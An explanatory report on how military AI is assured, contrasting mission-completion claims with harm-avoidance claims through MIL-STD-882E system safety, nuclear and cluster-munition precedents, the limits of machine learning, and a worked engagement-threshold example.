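# Mission completion and harm avoidance as goals of assurance in military AI

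## What is the difference between assuring a mission and avoiding harm?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, plan supply runs, fly drones and recognise targets. Before a commander relies on such a system, somebody has to show that it can be trusted. Engineers call the supporting arguments and evidence "assurance". In civilian safety work the central question is whether a product will hurt people, while a military buyer usually starts by asking whether the system will do its job in a war. The two questions overlap a good deal, but a system can pass on one and fail on the other.

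Take software that marks vehicles in drone video. Maven, a flagship Pentagon project that began in 2017, does roughly this. According to Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps commands find them and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Here are two claims that someone might want to establish about software of this kind, with invented numbers:

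- In daylight video from a given camera at a given height, the software marks at least 90 percent of the military vehicles in view.
- When crews follow their procedures, fewer than one in a thousand strikes that rely on the software's marks hits a civilian vehicle.

Evidence for the first claim is mission-completion assurance, which concerns whether a system will reliably do what its commanders want in the conditions of use. Evidence for the second is harm-avoidance assurance, which concerns whether harm to people will stay below a stated level, whether or not the system completes its task. Software that marked nothing at all would fail the first claim and satisfy the second, since no strike would rely on it. (The Pentagon's own term "mission assurance" means something else again: keeping essential functions and assets working under attack or failure.)

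The standard engineering definition of assurance can apply to both completing a mission and avoiding harm. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of a standard from three international standards bodies, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property of the system stays within stated limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The definition doesn't specify which property, so calling a military AI system "assured" means very little unless the claim is also stated.

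### The Pentagon's stated goal

Jane Pinelis ran the AI assurance directorate at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022) reported that her office aimed to supply arguments and evidence that AI systems can meet warfighters' requirements and perform adequately in an operational environment. The measures were technical performance, effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Effectiveness is how well a system accomplishes its mission when representative troops use it in realistic conditions. Suitability is how well a force can keep the system in use in the field, and survivability is how well the system withstands enemy action.

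Harm has a place in this scheme because safety is one component of suitability, alongside maintenance and training. Pinelis added that systems also conform to the department's responsible AI principles. But she summed up by saying that anything given to warfighters must be "an asset and not a liability", which most naturally means a liability to the warfighter. At the same event Alka Patel, a former responsible AI chief at the CDAO's predecessor, said privacy and safety needed more prominence in the department's discussions.

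The office's slides provide further evidence of this. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, Elliott (2022) gave the aim as justified confidence that systems "meet requirements and support mission through ethical action", and listed the people who need that confidence: warfighters, commanders, program managers, acquisition staff, regulators, taxpayers and international allies. The list omits people who live where the systems will operate. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) repeated the aim and the list almost word for word, so this was probably the office's settled wording.

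Other formulas from inside the defense establishment balance the two goals more evenly. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, sets three conditions for a trustworthy system. The system dependably does its intended job well, it dependably does nothing undesirable, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), by the Pentagon's responsible AI chief, gives similar conditions, that systems do what they should and don't do what they shouldn't, and adds that warfighters trust them. Both formulas leave room for harm avoidance, but someone still has to specify what the system must not do. "Undesirable" might mean killing bystanders, or it might mean draining the battery or giving away the unit's position.

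Current US policy addresses harm avoidance mainly by reference to law. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs national security agencies to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates in accordance with applicable laws, policies and guidance. The memorandum defines each of those four properties (steerability, for instance, is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives), but it does not define safety. Its opening section states that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The memorandum thus treats lower civilian harm as a hoped-for result of adopting AI and does not list it among the properties to assure.

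### Reliability and safety

The definitions of reliability and safety suggest that a system can be reliable without being safe, so the choice of claim matters. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) takes its definition of safety from an existing defence standard, as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Reliability therefore depends on whether behaviour meets a requirement, and safety on whether outcomes stay within a limit on harm. If the requirement leaves out a hazard, a system can meet it every time and still hurt people.

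Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has spent decades studying accidents in software-controlled systems, is the best-known advocate of treating the two separately. *Does valid data exist proving a correlation between Reliability Safety?* quotes one of her books: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components interact in a way nobody planned for or because the specification was unsafe to begin with. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, so the same component can be harmless in one place and deadly in another.

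The vehicle-marking software can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose its requirement is simply to mark trucks.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | The software marks nearly every truck on a supply road, and logistics officers use the counts to plan fuel deliveries. | The software marks trucks just as well, but a strike cell treats every truck on one road at night as hostile, and refugees travel on that road. |
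| **Unreliable** | The software crashes every hour, the screen visibly goes blank, and analysts go back to watching the video themselves. | The software marks tractors as military trucks, and a crew with seconds to decide has no other source. |

The fuel planners' software and the strike cell's software run identical code. More tests of how accurately it finds trucks would not have exposed the danger, because the danger lies in the assumption that a truck at night is an enemy truck.

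Reliability engineers reply that reliability and safety are correlated. The page that quotes Leveson also cites supporting field data from industrial plants, published by Ron Moore. Both sides can be right, because two separate properties can rise and fall together. When a valve breaks in a chemical plant, chemicals escape, so fewer breakdowns should mean fewer injuries. There is less reason to expect this correlation in weapons, because they do most of their damage when they work.

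### Whose harm counts

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin gave an example of how reliability and safety can conflict in weapons in a post to an engineering mailing list, *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?* (2016). You are bound to a chair while an enemy who is an excellent shot aims a rifle at you and tries to fire. The situation is unsafe if the rifle is dependable and safe if it never works.

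That verdict holds for the person in the chair, but a soldier who needs the same rifle to stop an attacker would call it dangerous if it jams. A claim that a military system limits harm therefore has to specify harm to whom. The system can harm its operators, as when a drone's battery catches fire on the launch rail, or friendly forces, as when the software marks an allied truck as hostile. It can also harm civilians. Lawful targets are a harder case because the weapon is meant to harm them, and a missile that harmed no one would be useless.

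The UK Ministry of Defence directive requires project teams to identify all the people an AI system affects, such as the ministry's personnel, civilians and the targets of military action. Teams must then assess the effect on each group and justify any negative effects as outweighed by positive ones. The directive separates harmful effects from "intended military effects", so the injury that an attacker means to inflict on a target is not a harmful effect in the directive's sense. Even when a force intends to use violence, however, it should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs the wider negative impact.

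The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), sets firmer limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explainer *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) names three basic rules for attacks. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives at all times, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack whose incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, a wording that Watchlist's *What does international law say about attacks on schools and hospitals* takes from the Red Cross study of customary law. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians, and all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. These rules are customary law and bind every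 party in every armed conflict, as ICRC's *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026) notes. Combatants have a narrower protection, a ban on weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

Even software that marked vehicles perfectly would settle only part of whether an attack complies with these rules. It would help with distinction, which includes telling a bus from an armoured carrier. Proportionality depends on who is near the carrier and what destroying it would gain, and a mark on the vehicle shows neither. Precautions depend mostly on what the crew does next.

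The proportionality rule sets no fixed limit on civilian harm. How much harm counts as excessive depends on the military advantage, so the legal limit depends on the value of the mission. A harm-avoidance claim with a fixed number, like the invented one above, could therefore be stricter than the law in one attack and looser in another.

### From requirement to use

Whether a military wants to assure a mission or avoid harm, it has to build that claim into a defense program early. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional process. The military first decides what it needs and expresses the most important needs as key performance parameters, measured properties that the system must reach for the program to be accepted. A contract then binds a company to build to specifications. In developmental testing,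 engineers check the product against the contract and those parameters. For aircraft, this phase centres on safety of flight. In operational testing, which the National Academies call "a mission capability assessment", representative personnel then use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers judge its effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality.

A system that fails operational testing returns to the developmental phase. One that passes goes to the field, and it reaches initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use it effectively. Full capability may follow several years later.

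Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract, which is based on the requirement. A harm that the requirement omits can therefore be missing from the contract and go untested. Operational testing is more likely to expose it, because real crews use the whole system in a realistic setting, but the purpose is still to find out whether the mission succeeds.

AI fits this route poorly. The National Academies committee found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, whose models encounter situations that were not in their training data and need retraining after they are fielded. Maven did not follow the route. The Air Force went outside the usual acquisition process and added it to the Distributed Common Ground System, an intelligence network already in service.

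### How deep the difference goes

The contrast is limited, because civilian regulators also accept some harm. They approve medicines with known side effects and cars that will certainly be in crashes. Tate argues that the confidence an authority needs before it permits a system depends on the benefits and risks that authority perceives. In his example of a self-driving car, a public safety regulator might tolerate less risk of injury than the manufacturer or an insurer would, but all three tolerate some. The British definition of "safe" likewise refers to unacceptable harm, which implies that some harm is acceptable.

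Militaries consider harm as well as the mission. The Pentagon has a long-standing system safety standard for accidental death, injury and damage, and its lawyers have become more cautious about civilians. According to Lawfare, an earlier version of the department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, but the updated version tells decision-makers to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. For example, an unidentified truck in drone video is initially presumed to be civilian. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the level of confidence in an AI system to match the acceptable "ethical, safety, security and mission risk", and it bars AI from applications where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

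The remaining difference is partly one of emphasis. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as GAO summarises it, the department is to measure new AI by its impact on the mission. The department has also long presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by building trust. A civilian safety regulator would probably not rank its aims that way.

The other difference, probably the more important one, is who sets the limit. The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft notes that when only a buyer and a seller are involved, the buyer often has the power to approve, while in regulated fields that power may belong to a third party such as a government body. A carmaker, for example, faces a regulator that neither builds nor drives the car. The Department of Defense, by contrast, writes the requirement, buys the system, uses it and decides how much risk to accept. Its operational test office is independent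 of the programs that buy weapons but is part of the same department. The law of war is an outside limit, but during a campaign the military's own commanders and lawyers apply it.

Avoiding harm therefore depends heavily on internal offices, and some evidence suggests that these have become weaker. Human Rights Watch charges in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that the department under Secretary Pete Hegseth has deliberately weakened the posts and mechanisms that exist to secure compliance with the law of war. That is an advocacy group's judgment, but the staffing figures are harder to dispute. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026.

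## Which harms does military system safety already cover?

The Department of Defense had a method for limiting harm, called system safety, long before it bought today's AI. The department's governing standard for it, *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, applies to every kind of defense system, including software, from design to disposal. It aims for acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost", so engineers have to make a system safer without making it ineffective, late or unaffordable.

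The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, still seems to be in force, with one amendment, Change 1, from September 2023. A catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text as the most current, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a May 2026 rule for one of its test centres. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a joint working group looked for a non-government standard to replace it. The group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one, partly because it didn't require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it. The group then reviewed the military standard itself and found 62 gaps, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E*, but a new edition, 882F, still needed approval in October 2024.

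### From hazard to accepted risk

Under the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an unplanned event that harms people, equipment, property or the environment. For example, the battery of a small drone under development could catch fire on the launch rail. The program team and its contractor look for hazards in the hardware and software, in how people operate the system, and in the place where they will use it. They draw on accident records from similar systems, and they have to consider the public as well as military personnel.

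Severity categories rate how bad the accident resulting from a hazard could be. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the outcomes in that category's row.

| Severity | What the accident could cause |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
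| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 |

A hazard that could kill one person is already in the scale's highest category, Catastrophic. A fire that could kill one soldier therefore gets the same rating as a missile malfunction that could kill a thousand townspeople, and so does the loss of an empty $10 million aircraft.

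The team then rates how likely the accident is over the life of one drone and reads the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to happen often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will happen several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to happen at some point) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
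| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never happen) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Improbable generally means less than one chance in a million. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Teams should use measured accident rates where good ones are available and the verbal descriptions otherwise. If a battery fire could kill a crew member and is likely to happen at some point in a drone's life, the risk is High.

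The best remedy is a design without the hazard, such as a battery that cannot burn. If that isn't feasible, engineers should try, in order, a design change that makes fires rarer or milder, a built-in device such as an automatic extinguisher, an alarm, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, they should avoid relying on those last four measures alone. A redesign that made fires unlikely would lower the battery's risk from High to Serious. The team would have to verify that the redesign worked.

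Somebody must accept the remaining risk before the program exposes people to it, and *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012) specifies who. The component acquisition executive, a service's top buying official, accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. (Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* reports that the Air Force has begun to turn its program executive officers into "portfolio acquisition executives".) For High and Serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree. This representative can speak for the drone's crew, but the procedure doesn't require a representative for civilians who live near the launch site.

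The 2012 edition keeps hazards under review for the life of the system, even after their risks have been accepted, and new accident data can prompt a new decision on whether to accept a risk. Under the previous edition, programs could "close" a hazard, and Rodriguez explains that they then failed to look for further ways to reduce the risk.

### How the standard treats software

The probability that software will fail is hard to estimate. Engineers have long records of how often a type of bolt breaks, but programmers usually write software for one application, and according to the Department of Defense standard, its chance of failure "cannot be based on historical data". How thoroughly engineers must check software therefore depends on the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has over dangerous equipment.

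| Control category | What the software does | Checks where a death is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in before an accident | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows an operator a warning that demands immediate action | The same |
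| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups in either case | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
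| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

Software that marks vehicles in drone video could fall into several of these categories. If a drone fires on the marks by itself, the software is autonomous. If a crew fires but has only seconds to decide and no other source of information, the software is probably closest to semi-autonomous. If the crew can check each mark against radar and a ground observer, a team could argue that the software is redundant fault tolerant and skip the analysis of the code. The same software can need different checks depending on the people and equipment around it, which fits Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system.

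A program can also leave the checks undone. If the software is autonomous or semi-autonomous and could kill someone, the team must then record the risk as High. The program manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

### Accidents and intended harm

All this work is meant to prevent mishaps. The standard defines a mishap as an "event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. Rodriguez notes that the drafters also added "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard, to emphasise that mishaps typically aren't planned.

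These words exclude much of what weapons do. Suppose a commander approves a strike on an ammunition store, expects it to kill two guards and a family next door, and judges the family's deaths proportionate. The bomb lands where the crew aimed it and kills all of them. The guards' deaths were intentional. Someone could call the family's deaths unintentional, since they were not the purpose of the strike, but the strike went to plan, so a search for unplanned events would probably miss them. If a faulty fin had steered the same bomb into a school, the deaths there would clearly be a mishap.

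Mistakes about targets fall somewhere in between. Suppose the software marks a farmer's tractor as a military truck and a crew destroys it. The crew meant to hit that object but did not mean to kill a farmer, so an engineer could reasonably treat the false mark as a hazard. The case is weaker if the software correctly marks a truck and the crew wrongly assumes that every truck on that road is hostile, because nothing in the equipment has malfunctioned. (US policy on autonomous weapons has a separate term, unintended engagement, for some of these cases.)

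The definition of a mishap does include one kind of planned harm, negative environmental impacts from planned events. Rodriguez explains that the drafters added this so that environmental specialists could use the same method. A program therefore has to assess the pollution from a routine firing exercise, but the definition has no similar clause for civilians killed in a routine strike.

Change 1 narrowed this gap. A Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm had called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as an abort after launch or an adjustable explosive yield. The amendment added a definition of civilian harm that covers civilian casualties from military operations during hostilities, whether intended or not. It also added civilian harm to the examples of requirements that a program must identify and pass on to its suppliers. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response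 (CHMR)* (2024), DeLuca and Vega, who lead system safety work in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, link the change to engineering done before a weapon is fired, including precision design, better sensors and AI tools for targeting.

The edits Hales lists do not change the definition of a mishap. A program can now write an abort function into a weapon's specification as a protection for civilians, but the risk matrix still rates mishaps, so it offers no obvious way to score the deaths a commander expects from a successful strike.

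### The always/never problem

With nuclear weapons, a safety feature can work directly against the mission. A warhead must always detonate when the proper authority orders it and must never detonate otherwise. Weapon designers call this the always/never problem.

Before 1968, the accepted risk of an accidental detonation ranged from one in a million to one in twenty thousand, depending on when officials had set it. Two B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Neither crash set off a nuclear explosion, but both spread radioactive contamination. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set stricter limits. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation could be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation,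 and at most one in a million in abnormal conditions, such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine.

Nobody can test a billion warheads, so designers put several barriers between a warhead and its firing signal and reason about each one. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three switches must close before the warhead can fire. Each has a one in a thousand chance of closing by accident and a one in a hundred chance of failing to close on command. If the switches are independent, the chance that all three close by accident is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The chance that all three close on command is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 percent. A single switch would work 99 percent of the time, but its accident risk would be a million times higher.

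A small loss of reliability can therefore bring a very large gain in safety, provided that the switches are independent. A fire that melts all three together could invalidate the calculation, so designers also include parts that fail early in a fire and leave the warhead unable to detonate.

Locks reduce readiness in another way. A coded lock stops a thief from arming a warhead, but it also stops an authorised crew that hasn't received the code, perhaps because an attack has cut its communications. A declassified study held by the National Security Archive considered this problem when the military planned to disperse its weapons widely and keep them on quick-reaction alert. It recommended improvements that would keep a satisfactory balance between peacetime safety and operational use. Department of Defense rules for nuclear weapons similarly call for advanced safety technology "consistent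 with cost and operational feasibility". The mission therefore limits safety here too, though Walske at least gave designers fixed numbers to meet. Some critics argue that militaries hold AI to much weaker limits.

### Cluster munitions

A warhead that fails to explode is mainly a problem for the force that needed it, but cluster munitions that fail also endanger civilians. These weapons scatter many small bomblets, some of which land without exploding. *New Policy for Cluster Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that these duds can still detonate years later. If a force scatters 10,000 bomblets, a 5 percent failure rate leaves 500 duds that farmers or children may find, while a 1 percent rate leaves 100.

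In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy to reduce the danger from unexploded cluster bomblets. The Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) presented the policy as a way to protect civilians. It would have required 99 percent of bomblets to explode on contact by 2018, and nobody could waive the requirement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. This reliability requirement served both the mission and civilian safety, because a bomblet that explodes when it should has its intended effect and doesn't remain as a hazard.

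However, the 2008 limit applied only to duds, so like the definition of a mishap, it covered what happens when a weapon malfunctions. A cluster bomb with no duds would still kill civilians in the area when it landed, and might kill slightly more of them because more bomblets would explode.

The limit never took full effect. In November 2017 the department issued a policy that "essentially reversed" it (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Combatant commanders may now use munitions that don't meet the 1 percent standard in extreme situations, to meet immediate warfighting demands. The department set no deadline for replacing the old stock and will keep it until better munitions are available. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* records that, when the policy was issued, the country had not budgeted for producing new cluster munitions for its own forces since 2007. Making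 bomblets more reliable benefited both commanders and civilians, but giving up the unreliable ones would have deprived commanders of a weapon that the department considers a military necessity.

### What machine learning breaks

These methods work best when engineers know how a system can fail and when it behaves in the field as it did in tests. Batteries and switches come close to meeting both conditions, but machine learning systems often meet neither, because developers train them on examples instead of writing their rules by hand.

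An engineer can list most of the ways a switch fails, such as sticking open or closed, but nobody can list in advance all the scenes on which an image model can fail. Any scene that differs from the training data in a way that affects the model's output could cause a failure. The standard also requires code analysis for the most dangerous software, but this helps less than usual with a neural network. The network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and its behaviour depends on what those numbers are.

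Stability is a more mixed case. A fixed model can give the same answer to the same image every time, which makes it about as stable as other software. But conditions change, as when snow falls or the enemy repaints its trucks, and retraining the model can spoil its performance on scenes it used to handle well. Teams following the standard are already supposed to watch for changes in a system's software, users and missions, so the standard covers all of this in principle. However, a team that retrains a model every month would have to redo much of its safety analysis each time.

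Machine learning probably weakens the assumption about backups the most. The less demanding software categories rely on a person or device to notice a fault and act on it. Operators notice when software crashes, but a false mark looks the same as a correct one. A second model may not help much. If two models each get one vehicle in a hundred wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one in ten thousand. But models trained on the same images may make the same mistakes, and both could then be wrong about as many as one in a hundred.

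Much of the method still applies. The severity of an accident doesn't depend on how the software works, and a team can remove a hazard by design, for example by leaving the weapon off the drone. The standard also stopped relying on failure statistics for software in 2012, well before most military machine learning. The group reviewing the standard includes the Pentagon's AI office, according to DeLuca and Vega, so a future edition may address learned behaviour more directly.

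## When does doing what commanders want also avoid harm, and when does it not?

System safety deals mainly with accidents and leaves commanders to judge most of the harm weapons do when they work as intended. How much this limit matters depends on what commanders want. If they have strong reasons of their own to avoid hitting the wrong people, a system that reliably does what they want will usually spare bystanders. US officials have argued for years that commanders have such reasons.

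### Why the two goals often agree

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist whose former Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. He told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do. He said unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well", and that commanders and operators have a strong incentive to get weapons right because their lives may depend on them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Horowitz adds that careful reviews can make troops trust a new weapon more and so use it more effectively.

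Errors can also hurt the force that makes them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and a Navy F/A-18, in 2 of its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The day after the Patriot hit the Tornado, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. The Army also kept its Patriots on standby for a time to prevent them from firing automatically. The coalition therefore lost two aircraft, a radar and some of its missile defense, so its commanders had every reason to want a Patriot that recognised friendly aircraft.

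More accurate weapons can also spare bystanders. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it with hundreds of bombs over seven years, and then a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. An accurate weapon needs fewer shots and can carry a smaller warhead, so less of the blast reaches people nearby. AI could also help by finding civilians in drone video that analysts have no time to watch, or by predicting the effects of a strike so that planners can pick a safer angle.

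The same paper argues that sound military doctrine condemns indiscriminate force as a waste of scarce resources. In Iraq, for example, US commanders tried to limit damage to infrastructure that terrorist groups controlled, because someone would have to rebuild it. The paper calls the result "a convergence between military effectiveness and humanitarian protection".

A second US paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), argues that weapons that do what commanders intend will help them obey the law of war and minimise harm to civilians, because commanders intend to do both. A third, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), applies the argument to testing. It says that states have "every incentive to develop reliable systems" and that rigorous tests serve both military and humanitarian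 interests. For example, if a test shows that a missile mistakes buses for tanks, fixing the fault helps the gunner hit the intended target and protects bus passengers.

Some people who want stricter rules use the same reasoning. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, and presents this as necessary to preserve military effectiveness.

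### What commanders don't know

Commanders can avoid an unpredictable weapon only if they can tell it is unpredictable. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks complex systems may behave as expected in nearly all conditions. But nobody can check every condition, so users can't be sure which untested ones are safe. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

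Very rare errors also become likely with enough use. During the 2003 invasion, 60 Patriot batteries operated alongside coalition aircraft that flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between them. If, hypothetically, a battery mistakenly shot down a coalition aircraft in one of every million encounters, three million encounters would lead to about three shoot-downs. A test of a thousand encounters would probably reveal no errors.

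Machine learning makes such gaps in testing more likely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest images that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Troops who trust the model too much may not notice the errors.

### Competition, and losses that fall on others

Commanders may also knowingly accept a weapon that isn't ready. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that although militaries want systems they can trust and forces they can control, fear that a rival will field AI first could lead each side to cut its testing short, in a "race to the bottom" on safety. Militaries already tolerate many accidents as part of preparing for war. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020.

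His best evidence is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow pattern called a vortex ring state. In April 2000 that pattern caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The military had skipped the tests despite its strong interest in keeping its own people alive.

The V-22 is a single program from before modern AI, so it doesn't establish that AI programs are skipping tests now, but there are signs of similar pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the secretary has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". A Lawfare essay argues that military AI development has no finish line and that talk of winning a race rewards speed over caution. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) puts much of the blame on AI companies and some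 AI safety organisations, which it accuses of replacing established safety methods with vague ones that speed up military adoption.

The agreement argument is weakest where the losses fall on outsiders. Economists call harm that a decision imposes on other people an externality, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long line of research in which externalities and competition both lead to more risk-taking. When a weapon hits a friendly jet, the force that bought the weapon loses a jet and a pilot. When it hits a farmer, most of the loss falls on the farmer's family, who had no say in the weapon's requirements. Their loss affects the commander through the law, public opinion, allies and war aims such as the rebuilding of Iraq. Those influences can be strong, but leaders can give them less weight, as the Pentagon did when it kept cluster munitions that exceeded its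 own limit on duds.

Two of the US arguments may also weaken as weapons improve. Wasted shots matter less to a force with thousands of cheap drones than to one with a few expensive missiles. Accuracy reduces the harm per strike, but total harm also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose a new weapon cuts civilian deaths from two per strike to one, and commanders, reassured, carry out 300 strikes instead of 100. Civilian deaths then rise from 200 to 300.

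### The engagement threshold

A simple calculation shows how these different stakes affect a decision to fire. Suppose software spots a vehicle and estimates the probability, p, that it is a military target. Let B be the value of hitting a real target and H the cost of hitting a wrong one, and let holding fire count as zero. Firing then has an expected value of

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The expected value of engaging is positive when the probability of a right hit, p, is greater than H/(B + H), so that fraction is the engagement threshold. If a wrong hit does as much harm as a right one does good (H = B), the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm (H = 9B), the threshold is 0.9.

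Suppose the software reports 1,000 contacts. It gives 200 of them a 0.99 probability of being real targets, another 300 a probability of 0.8, and the remaining 500 a probability of 0.2. If those estimates are right, 538 of the contacts are real targets. The force fires at the first two groups if the threshold is 0.5, but only at the first group if it is 0.9.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
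| Correct engagements | 438 | 198 |
| Wrong engagements | 62 | 2 |
| Real targets missed | 100 | 340 |
| Total value if H = B | 376B | 196B |
| Total value if H = 9B | −120B | 180B |

The software is identical in every cell, but its value changes with H. At a threshold of 0.5, it is very useful if H equals B and worse than having no software if H is 9B. Testing the software alone could not show which case applies, because H depends on who might get hurt and how much weight their injuries receive.

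Engineers describe the same trade-off using precision, the share of engagements that hit real targets, and recall, the share of real targets that the force engages. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases precision from 88 to 99 percent but cuts recall from 81 to 37 percent. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the mission should determine the balance. A system that picks targets for attack may need high precision, while a surveillance system may need high recall, since a false alarm there mostly wastes an analyst's time.

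The calculation also quantifies the externality. Suppose a wrong hit causes losses of 9B in total, but the commander counts only 1B of that, for the wasted munition and bad publicity. The commander chooses a threshold of 0.5 and fires at the 300 contacts in the middle group. By the commander's count, those engagements gain 180B, since 240 are right and 60 are wrong. When everyone's losses are counted in full, the same engagements lose 300B.

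A high threshold protects people only if the software's probabilities are accurate. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects. The networks were more than 99.6 percent confident, so errors like these would pass a threshold of 0.9.

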